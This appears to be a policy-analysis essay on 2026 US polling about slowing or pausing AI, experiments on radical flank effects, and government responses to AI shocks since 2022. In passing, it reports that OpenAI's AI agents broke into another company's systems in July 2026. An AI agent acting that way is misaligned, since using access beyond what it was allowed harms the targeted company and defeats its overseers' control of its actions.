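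CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but very few want to stop it completely. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 55 percent called a slowdown good and 13 percent bad. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, respondents chose among four speeds for AI, and 77 percent chose either stopping or slowing down.

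| Pollster | Choice | For restraint | Against | Neither | For restraint, of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a pause and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 7% | 73% |
| Public First | Pause or continue | 48% | 31% | 22% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | A slowdown is good or bad | 55% | 13% | 32% | 81% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop, slow down, same pace or speed up | 77% | 19% | 4% | 80% |

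AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September about the present pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". This result doesn't belong in the table because people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law against it.

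### Why the numbers differ

Part of the difference between polls comes from respondents who didn't take a side. Support in the Data for Progress poll was 20 points higher than in Public First's, but the gap shrinks to 12 points when undecided respondents are excluded. The same exclusion almost eliminates the 22-point gap between the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac results.

The remaining 12 points probably come from the form of the question. Data for Progress asked for a verdict on one proposal, and people tend to approve of a reasonable-sounding proposal when nobody gives them an alternative. Public First offered two opposing positions, each with a reason attached. Here are its options, in substance, next to Quinnipiac's:

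| | Public First | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | AI is advanced enough, so pause work on more powerful models to limit the risks: 48% | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated: 30%. Slow down for the same purpose: 47% |
| Carrying on | Keep working on more powerful models, because they could greatly benefit humanity: 31% | Continue at the current pace: 14%. Speed up: 5% |
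| No choice | Don't know: 22% | No answer: 4% |

Quinnipiac's most popular answer, slowing down, was not available to the people Public First polled. Suppose that everyone who told Quinnipiac "stop" would have told Public First "pause", and that everyone who wanted the current pace or a faster one would have said "continue". To match Public First's totals, the 47 percent who wanted to slow down would then have to split roughly like this:

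- pause: 48 − 30 = 18 points
- continue: 31 − 19 = 12 points
- don't know: 22 − 4 = 18 points

The polls had different samples, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the largest group of Americans has no firm view on a pause. These people would probably be happy with licences or a waiting period. Either advocates or opponents of a ban could win many of them over.

Offering a middle option changes the results even more. Ipsos (2026) asked 1,272 adults in March, "How would you describe the impact artificial intelligence (AI) is having on society today?" 54 percent chose "mix of positive and negative", 36 percent a negative answer and 9 percent a positive one. A Quinnipiac poll published the same month asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and 55 percent expected more harm. The questions differ in other ways, but many of those 55 percent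 would surely have chosen "mix" if it had been offered.

Stopping AI also means different things in different polls. CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. The 30 percent in Quinnipiac's poll wanted to stop only powerful systems, and only until somebody had evaluated their safety, so the two results do not really conflict.

### China and the pollsters' sponsors

Most respondents seem to favor caution on AI even when polls mention competition with China. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose careful development. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of staying in the lead, although 69 percent also thought it important to compete with China (El Balad,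 *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in Arabic).

The respondents to the CBS poll were less consistent. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China but also wanted development to slow down. Both can happen only if China slows down too. Some may have had an agreement with China in mind, but it seems more likely that most had not compared their two answers. A president who opposed a pause would make them choose, and the pause could then lose much of its support on the right. Irtafax notes that nearly half of Trump's voters think the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead means taking risks.

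Groups with a position on AI have paid for many of the other polls, and the results differ a lot. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute, which favours strict regulation, asked 1,228 people to choose between banning the development of more powerful AI and having no regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 48 percent preferred the ban and 18 percent no regulation. When the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, offered a similar choice about a year later, 30 percent favoured a ban and 34 percent favoured unregulated development, The Greek Courier (2026) reported.

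About a third of the people in each poll chose neither, so the undecided cannot explain the difference, but the wording probably can. The AI Policy Institute's ban covered only more powerful systems, while Searchlight seems to have asked about banning AI research in general, which sounds like giving up medical advances and useful software too. When Searchlight added regulation as an alternative, 62 percent chose it and 18 percent chose the ban. Sponsors choose the wording, so its effect is hard to separate from their influence. It is sensible to trust an advocacy group's poll more when the result is unwelcome to the group.

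Few pollsters ask who should be in charge of AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until AI is proved safe. Asked who should decide how the most advanced AI develops, they ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 percent wanted companies to meet safety standards and get approval from a government board before releasing advanced models, a requirement similar to the licence in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act.

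The public has much less faith that the government could regulate AI well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters doubt the federal government can do so properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. Voters who want a regulator but expect it to fail may not mind much if Congress never creates one.

### Did the events of 2026 change minds?

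In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and in September researchers at leading AI companies warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. If shocks make radical proposals more feasible mainly by changing public opinion, answers to the same poll question should differ before and after these events.

Quinnipiac provides the cleanest comparison. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the September poll, after both the break-in and the warnings, it was 53 percent. If each poll has a margin of error of about three points, the margin on the difference between them is

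√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

so the two-point fall is well within it. A large increase in alarm would have been visible. But the question was about daily life, and people can become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their minds about the chatbot they use at work.

Older series also show that opinion can move a long way without an accident. In Pew Research Center's (2026) regular surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was 52 percent again in June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, although only 9 percent were more excited than concerned, the lowest since Pew began asking. In the yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good fell from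 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. That rise returned opinion to about its 2023 level, although the last two figures alone would look like a sudden backlash.

Anger has grown more steadily. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. The second survey came after the July break-in, but the surveys were nearly two years apart, so they can't show how much the break-in contributed. AP-NORC found a similar rise in concern about AI's environmental effects. Common Dreams reported that about two-thirds of Democrats are now highly concerned, up from about half in 2025. These concerns are more about water and electricity use than about losing control of AI.

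The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better designed to detect the effect of a shock. It asked the same core questions of about 1,300 adults in February and March and of a similar number between 16 June and 19 July. Repeating the questions in the autumn would isolate the effect of the year's events much better than a two-year comparison.

Public opinion had little room to shift in any case. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Three years later, Quinnipiac's figures were 77 and 5 percent. Fear of disaster is not new either. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported on a poll from May of that year, and Public First found in September 2026 that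 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The pollsters in each pair asked different questions, so these comparisons can't measure small changes, but they make a large one unlikely.

These polls don't fit the simplest version of Overton's theory, in which politicians wait for public support, because a majority already supported slowing AI down in 2023. A crisis could still help by making people care more or by changing what officials and companies want, but persuading the public would add little, since most people already agree.

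### How much people care

Most pollsters ask what people think about AI, but few ask whether it would change their vote. In a late August Reuters/Ipsos poll, 47 percent of registered voters said the cost of living would be the single most important factor in their midterm vote (Ipsos, *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters*, 2026). The March Ipsos poll didn't list AI among the most important problems facing the country, and only 6 percent chose "other", though some people who worry about AI may have picked jobs instead. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) likewise concludes that voters are wary of AI but don't yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes.

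Priorities can change quickly, however. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that the share of likely voters who named threats to democracy as the top issue rose from 18 to 28 percent between June and July. A serious AI accident might similarly raise the share who name AI, at least for a while. Birkland and the other theorists of attention would expect a shock to have this effect, and polls that measure only approval would miss it.

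Campaigners have some evidence that AI already affects votes. In October, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group for strong AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said that money from AI companies' political committees would make them less likely to support a candidate, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). But people are poor judges of what will sway them, and asking about one donor makes that donor seem more important than it will be when voters also weigh party and many other issues.

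Polls also tend to leave out the costs of AI proposals or put them on somebody else. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. A slowdown would most obviously hurt AI companies, whose leaders three-quarters of the same respondents distrust. Pollsters would be posing a harder question if they asked people whether they would accept a smaller pension. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent in a day after the Democrats won the midterms, partly because investors expected tighter limits on AI. The prospect of a slowdown thus cost people with retirement accounts a little money. A permanent ban could cost them much more, but none of September's headline questions mentioned that cost.

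### Voters and legislators

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He did so on 3 September, three years after the YouGov poll and six days before Data for Progress reported 68 percent support. Most Democrats considering a presidential run have avoided his earlier proposal to pause AI development, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

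The same article shows how quickly politicians can move on a related issue. In late 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on new data centres, and most Democrats who were asked about it rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum wanted states to pause construction. The AP-NORC poll that Common Dreams reported found about 60 percent support for limits on new data centres, less than several polls found for slowing AI. But data centres directly affect the people who live near them. Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026) lists a May survey in which 55 percent said they would oppose one in their own community, and a September survey in which people worried most about water and the electricity grid. Voters can take such complaints to a councillor or state legislator, whereas no local official can stop a training run. Even so,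 a national moratorium that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in June was still in committee after the election, as NDTV noted.

In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Neither party has much to lose from moving first, so a politician in either has an opening, but neither party is sure of a reward. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67 percent disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, which could tempt Democrats to make it a partisan issue.

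Surveys of officials and experts have mostly not covered which institutions are feasible. According to an account reproduced in Currier (2026), the consultancy Penta Group asked 2,060 federal policymakers and their staff in April about their own use of AI, and found that 13 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans do not use it in their daily work. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023, and found that Republicans had moved to majority support for regulating AI after ChatGPT appeared. Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts in 2023 what AI laboratories should do, and nearly all wanted risk assessments and outside audits before release, which does not show whether they expected Congress to block such measures.

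A more useful survey would ask members of Congress, anonymously, whether they would vote for a licensing agency, a pause or a treaty, and how many colleagues they think would join them. If many more said yes in private than have in public, Kuran's theory would apply to AI, and support in Congress could grow quickly after a shock. If few said yes, even 68 percent support among voters would be a poor guide to what Congress might pass.

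## Experiments on whether radical proposals change what people accept

Campaigners for a ban or a treaty have to decide how much to ask for without knowing how many legislators privately agree with them. Some think they should ask for everything now. If MIRI demands a worldwide limit on training runs, a licensing bill like the MONITOR Act may start to look like a compromise. Slow Boring gives the example of Joe Biden's 2020 health care plan, which would have seemed aggressively liberal in 2012 but came across as fairly moderate after Bernie Sanders had campaigned for single-payer insurance in 2016. Also, if everyone who wants a treaty asks only for safety tests, officials may never learn that these people think tests are not enough.

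Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, made the opposite case in 2024. He argued that busy officials judge a proposal partly by how credible its supporters seem, so an extreme demand can discredit the person making it, their allies, and milder ideas. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had written in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Levin said people regularly mentioned bombing data centres to him as an example of an extreme idea. Sometimes it seemed to make a milder idea sound reasonable, and sometimes they took it as proof that people worried about AI want crazy things. Often they took it as a sign that such people are socially clumsy and don't understand how politics works.

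Levin thought effective lobbyists look for small gains that are useful in themselves and leave less to ask for later. His example was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers of the largest models report to the government. He pointed out that an office with that authority already existed, so a later government could expand it instead of creating a new one. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this gain was easier to reverse than Levin had hoped. But the AI institute that the Commerce Department founded around the same time survived under a new name, and the SAFE AI Act would now give it real powers.

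Another advocate replied that he had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none had mentioned radical ideas. They complained about visitors who didn't understand how a proposal gets approved. However, the policymakers may have been too polite to tell an advocate of strong measures that his ideas annoyed them.

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore, who organises the campaign group PauseAI US, argues for patience with radical demands. She thinks people absorb their idea of what is acceptable from their culture and remember only how their views compared with everyone else's, so someone who sees herself as ahead of her time will assume she always supported same-sex marriage. Elmore says AI safety experts told her about three years ago that a pause was almost impossible. By June 2026, Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, was calling the risk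 of extinction from AI the country's "highest and most urgent national priority".

A 1973 experiment by the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman supports Elmore's point about memory. They reported that high-school students who had changed their minds about school busing during a discussion misremembered their original opinions as close to their new ones. But Elmore also notes that a pause already polled well in 2023, so the change she describes is mostly in what experts and politicians are willing to say. If people forget their old opinions, asking them later what changed their minds won't work well. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who sees the radical proposal.

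### A moderate proposal beside an extreme one

People who make bold demands hope for what psychologists would call a contrast effect, in which an extreme option makes a moderate one look milder. Levin fears something closer to assimilation, in which the extreme option's bad reputation spreads to similar ones.

The political scientist Gabor Simonovits found a contrast effect in six survey experiments, published in 2017, with about 4,000 participants. Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy* describes the choices he offered on immigration, welfare, abortion and the minimum wage. On wages, the moderate options were to raise the federal minimum to $10.10 an hour or keep it at $7.25. Some participants also saw an extreme option, either $15.10 or $5.10. Adding an extreme option made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support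 for it, though the effects were fairly small. Participants' own positions on the issues did not detectably change.

This is the best experimental evidence for making bold demands, because Simonovits varied only the proposals. It suggests that voters who hear about the Sanders-Casar ban will see a licence as more centrist. But minimum wage proposals differ only in amount, whereas a joint international laboratory is a different kind of policy from a ban and might not look milder beside one. The wage that Simonovits used as the extreme proposal has since become ordinary in some places, and California's minimum has been above $15 since 2023. Fast-food workers campaigned for years for that wage, and the effects of a long campaign are hard to reproduce in a survey.

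Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated radical demands from radical tactics. Their subject was the radical flank effect, the change in support for moderates that comes from the presence of a more extreme group. They told 1,656 people about a group called Climate Action Today. In some versions it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and in others it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it out of 100:

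| First group's tactics | First group's demand was moderate | First group's demand was radical |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.44 | 70.19 |
| Violent or destructive | 73.52 | 72.80 |

Averaging over the two demands gives the effect of radical tactics on support for the moderate group:

((73.52 − 68.44) + (72.80 − 70.19)) / 2 ≈ 3.8 points

Averaging over the two kinds of tactics gives the effect of a radical demand:

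((70.19 − 68.44) + (72.80 − 73.52)) / 2 ≈ 0.5 points

With a sample of this size, the margin of error on each effect is roughly 2.7 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit to moderates from a radical demand, but there is no sign of one. An earlier experiment on animal rights, with 1,116 participants, had much the same result, except that a radical demand made people identify somewhat more with the moderate group.

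Radical demands greatly reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 4.46 on a seven-point scale when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animal products. Radical tactics lowered support about half as much as radical demands did.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design encourages participants to contrast the two groups, because they read about one after the other. Outside an experiment, people may hear about the groups weeks apart, and opponents will insist that the two are the same. The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Simonovits, who found that radical proposals alone were enough to produce the effect. One possible reason is that he asked about policies without linking them to an organisation, whereas people may distrust a group because of what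 it wants.

Radical demands in the AI debate mostly come from people using conventional tactics. MIRI published a draft treaty and Sanders introduced a bill, although activists from a small group called Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. If the climate result carries over, the treaty and the bill will do little to help the licensing bills, and most of the backlash will fall on MIRI and Sanders.

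Contrast can also work against campaigners. The forum post *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* points out that someone who wants to exclude a position can make it look fringe by inventing a new compromise. Anthropic's October draft, under which the government would need a judge's order to block a model, could make the MONITOR Act look fringe in this way, whatever Anthropic intended.

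### When the tactics are radical

Much of the research on radical flanks is about disruptive protest, and its most consistent finding is that disruption makes the activists themselves less popular. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, on causes including animal rights, abortion and opposition to Trump, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the movement. Two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain, also found that disruption made the activists less popular. But the studies found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

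*Out of the labs and into the streets*, an experiment with a large American sample on protests by scientists, found a similar split. Participants liked activists less for civil disobedience than for a legal march, but the kind of protest made no difference to support for ending new oil and gas drilling. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found instead that reading about activists who blocked public transport and damaged infrastructure reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and that more extreme protests reduced it more. Reading about these protests did not increase support for moderate climate activists.

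Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report two experiments with different results in *The Radical Flank*. In one, about a British university's cuts to sustainable catering (485 participants), a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the other, about an American anti-fracking movement (455 participants), its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

Chance alone could cause some of this disagreement. A gain of 3.8 points in the climate experiment is about 0.14 standard deviations. To detect an effect that small four times out of five, a study comparing two equal groups needs about

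2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.14² = 800 people in each group

A study with 485 people in two groups would detect the flank effect only about a third of the time. Smaller experiments will therefore often miss a real effect, and those that do find one will tend to overestimate its size.

Evidence from real protests also suggests a small effect. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed people in Britain around the time Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, think surveys around real events give only very slight support for flank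 effects.

Berglund and colleagues studied Just Stop Oil's whole campaign, from 2022 to 2025. The group got more newspaper coverage in April 2023 than Extinction Rebellion, which held a march that month with hundreds of times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest. Newspapers mostly treated Just Stop Oil as a story about disorder and crime, and the Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles mentioning the group. The campaign did not turn the public against Britain's Net Zero policies. Its main demand was narrow and concerned new oil and gas licences, which it made a bigger issue and forced politicians to address. A group that disrupted traffic to demand one specific AI rule might get a similar response from politicians, but a treaty with dozens of articles would be harder to convey through hostile headlines.

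*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from Germany on how long such effects last. The study used a language model to rate the stance of 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments towards Fridays for Future, the moderate youth movement. It compared the articles and comments that followed coverage of the more radical Last Generation with those that followed coverage of Fridays for Future itself. Within 30 days, coverage of Last Generation was associated with more favourable articles about the moderates and more favourable comments in left-leaning outlets, but with less favourable comments in right-leaning ones. Over longer periods there was no benefit, and comments in left-leaning outlets were less favourable than expected from the comparison.

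In the American experiments, by contrast, Simpson and colleagues found that the flank effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. People who comment on news articles are probably more partisan than people who answer surveys, which may explain part of the difference. Neither result is much evidence about AI while the parties have no settled positions on it. If one party adopts the cause, a radical flank could start to help moderates with that party's supporters and hurt them with everyone else.

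### What people will say in public

Other researchers have studied what makes people willing to voice an opinion they already hold. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) recruited 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh area. They told half the participants that Hillary Clinton had won the county in 2016, and the other half that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. Both statements were true. They then told participants about a group that wants to cut immigration, quoted its founder's view that American culture needs a European-American majority, and offered each person a dollar to authorise a donation to it. Half the participants expected their decision to stay anonymous, while the other half had reason to think their neighbours would see it.

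| What participants learned | Donated when anonymous | Donated when visible |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump barely changed anonymous donations but raised visible ones by 13 points. It also raised participants' average estimate of how many local voters held strong anti-immigrant views, from 42.6 to 50.1 percent. In a second experiment, about 1,800 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more if the person had donated publicly in an area that Trump won, perhaps because they suspected the person was only going along with the neighbours.

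The experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues is close to a test of Kuran's theory of hidden preferences, and its results support the theory. They also suggest a limit, because news that an opinion was popular raised visible donations only to about the level of anonymous ones. If an AI accident worked the same way in Congress, it would bring out existing support for a treaty without adding any. The experiment used an election, which showed people what others thought. An accident would give people information about AI, so it would have this effect only if they learned from the reaction that many others were worried too.

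Who speaks first may matter a good deal. *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms* (Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt, 2025) found in experiments that anti-immigrant statements by mainstream politicians weakened norms of tolerance more than similar statements by radical-right politicians. Only the radical-right statements provoked a backlash among left-wing people. Fear of AI is a very different subject, and expressing it breaks no norm of tolerance, but the finding is still a reason to expect Romney's warning to have more effect than a similar one by MIRI.

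### Experiments on AI itself

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. These results are evidence against the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing.

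Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against one version of Levin's argument, in which radical claims take attention away from moderate causes. It doesn't address his main worry, which is about the reputation of lobbyists, because they measured concern about risks. Greater concern also doesn't show that people want any particular institution.

The effect of an AI accident is harder to study with experiments. Reading a paragraph about an invented accident is much less alarming than living through a real one. If researchers use a real accident, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, many people in the comparison group will already have heard of it, so the experiment will understate its effect. Repeated polls like Quinnipiac's avoid both problems but can't separate the accident's effect from the effects of other news.

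Conjoint experiments are well suited to comparing treaties or regulators. Participants choose between options whose features all vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much support each feature adds or removes. In an AI treaty, these features include the members, the limit, the inspection system and the penalties. Researchers can't tell from a single question about the Sanders-Casar bill whether its opponents object to the ban itself, the prison terms, or the absence of China.

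*The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences* (2024) reports two experiments that apply this method to politicians, with about 2,000 people each in the United States and Israel. Candidates lost support when they proposed radical solutions and when they spoke in a rigid, dogmatic way, even among voters of their own party. The average loss was 16 percentage points.

The penalty for supporting a ban on superintelligence is probably smaller, because most voters in the Data for Progress poll liked the idea when they heard it described. But the experiments found a separate penalty for style, so a senator could avoid some of the total penalty by sounding less certain, without changing the bill.

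### From survey answers to institutions

Nearly all these experiments measure the attitudes of ordinary people, usually within minutes of exposure, and legislators may react differently. An official who has met both MIRI and a group that wants licensing knows they are separate, so the guilt by association that Levin describes might be weaker in Washington than among voters. It could also be stronger, because officials have little time and a colleague may ask why they met with extremists.

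Evidence about parties is rare, but Valentim found that far-right parties in Switzerland moved further right when referendums showed that far-right positions were more popular than expected. If AI politics worked similarly, a surprisingly good result for a ban would make its existing supporters bolder but might not win over anyone else.

The flank experiments also measure the wrong outcome for someone who wants a treaty. They test whether a radical group helps a moderate one, and in the AI debate the moderate proposal is licensing, which most people already support. A few more points of public approval would do little for a licensing bill that is short of votes in the Senate, and even less for a treaty.

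The evidence therefore supports Levin's advice more strongly for an organisation that wants a licensing law soon, because a radical demand would lose it support and gain it little. An organisation that will settle only for a treaty has less to lose by saying so, and over several years it may benefit from the forgetting that Elmore describes. The two organisations could work separately on the same problem. Simpson and colleagues suspect that moderates gain most when they openly distance themselves from the radicals, and a single organisation asking for both a licensing law and a treaty cannot do that.

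## What governments did after AI shocks, 2022 to 2026

The years from 2022 to 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment on how governments respond to AI shocks, since researchers cannot stage a real accident and then count legislators' votes. In that period, governments had to respond to a chatbot that surprised them, a break-in by AI agents, and laboratory chiefs who asked to slow down. The responses that needed the fewest people to agree came fastest.

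### ChatGPT and the first policy window

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 hurt nobody, but officials were soon discussing AI risks that most of them had ignored. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No government adopted the pause, but testing and reporting became respectable policy ideas.

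President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Britain opened the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, two days later. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans.

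When ChatGPT was released, the EU was already considering the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Legislators then added rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft hardly mentioned. Those rules have applied since August 2025 (The Framework, 2026). This is how Kingdon would expect a policy window to work, with a law that was already prepared passing with a new part added.

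The US Congress had no such bill. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door forums on AI, mostly remembered for the technology executives who attended. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy for the failure of several bipartisan bills, including ones on election deepfakes and high-risk systems. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away. A lack of public concern was probably not the main obstacle, since most voters already wanted AI to slow down in 2023, though open hearings might have informed more people.

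At the end of 2024, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) that campaigners had sought more than the political opportunity allowed. His main example was SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Leicht saw two drawbacks to asking for strict rules early. Officials remember warnings that have not come true and discount later ones, and a rule against future harm creates paperwork immediately without noticeably improving anyone's life. He thought campaigners should have concentrated on the safety institutes, which met little opposition and could advise governments when the next opportunity came.

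He expected the opponents of SB 1047 to regroup quickly, but California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after the veto. The American institute did survive a change of president, but it is in poor condition. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Founding an institute was easy because it threatened nobody, but this also meant that few people had a reason to fight for its budget.

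### The retreat

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Like Sputnik, it was a shock about a rival's abilities, and it strengthened the case for developing AI faster. At the Paris summit in February, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

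The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the actions that followed, including a plan in July 2025 to remove "onerous regulations" and an executive order in December against differing state AI laws. Congress had declined to block state AI laws in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

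The pressure affected state legislation anyway. In the week of the December order, New York's governor proposed replacing the text of her state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, with the text of California's, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The EU also retreated, postponing its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, though it left the rules for general-purpose models in force.

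This period began and ended because of an election and fear of China, not because of any accident. Both causes belong to what Kingdon calls the politics stream.

### The order that switched off Claude Fable

The White House began moving back towards oversight in the spring of 2026, again without an accident. Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April, and the model's ability to find security flaws alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels. Trump planned to sign an order on AI oversight on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives. He signed a narrower version on 2 June (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, and the order ruled out compulsory licensing. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI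 order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that this closely resembled the Biden requirement Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, except that Biden's was mandatory.

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two were the same model with and without certain safeguards. Anthropic could not sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

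HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Letting a foreigner inside the United States use controlled technology can also count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

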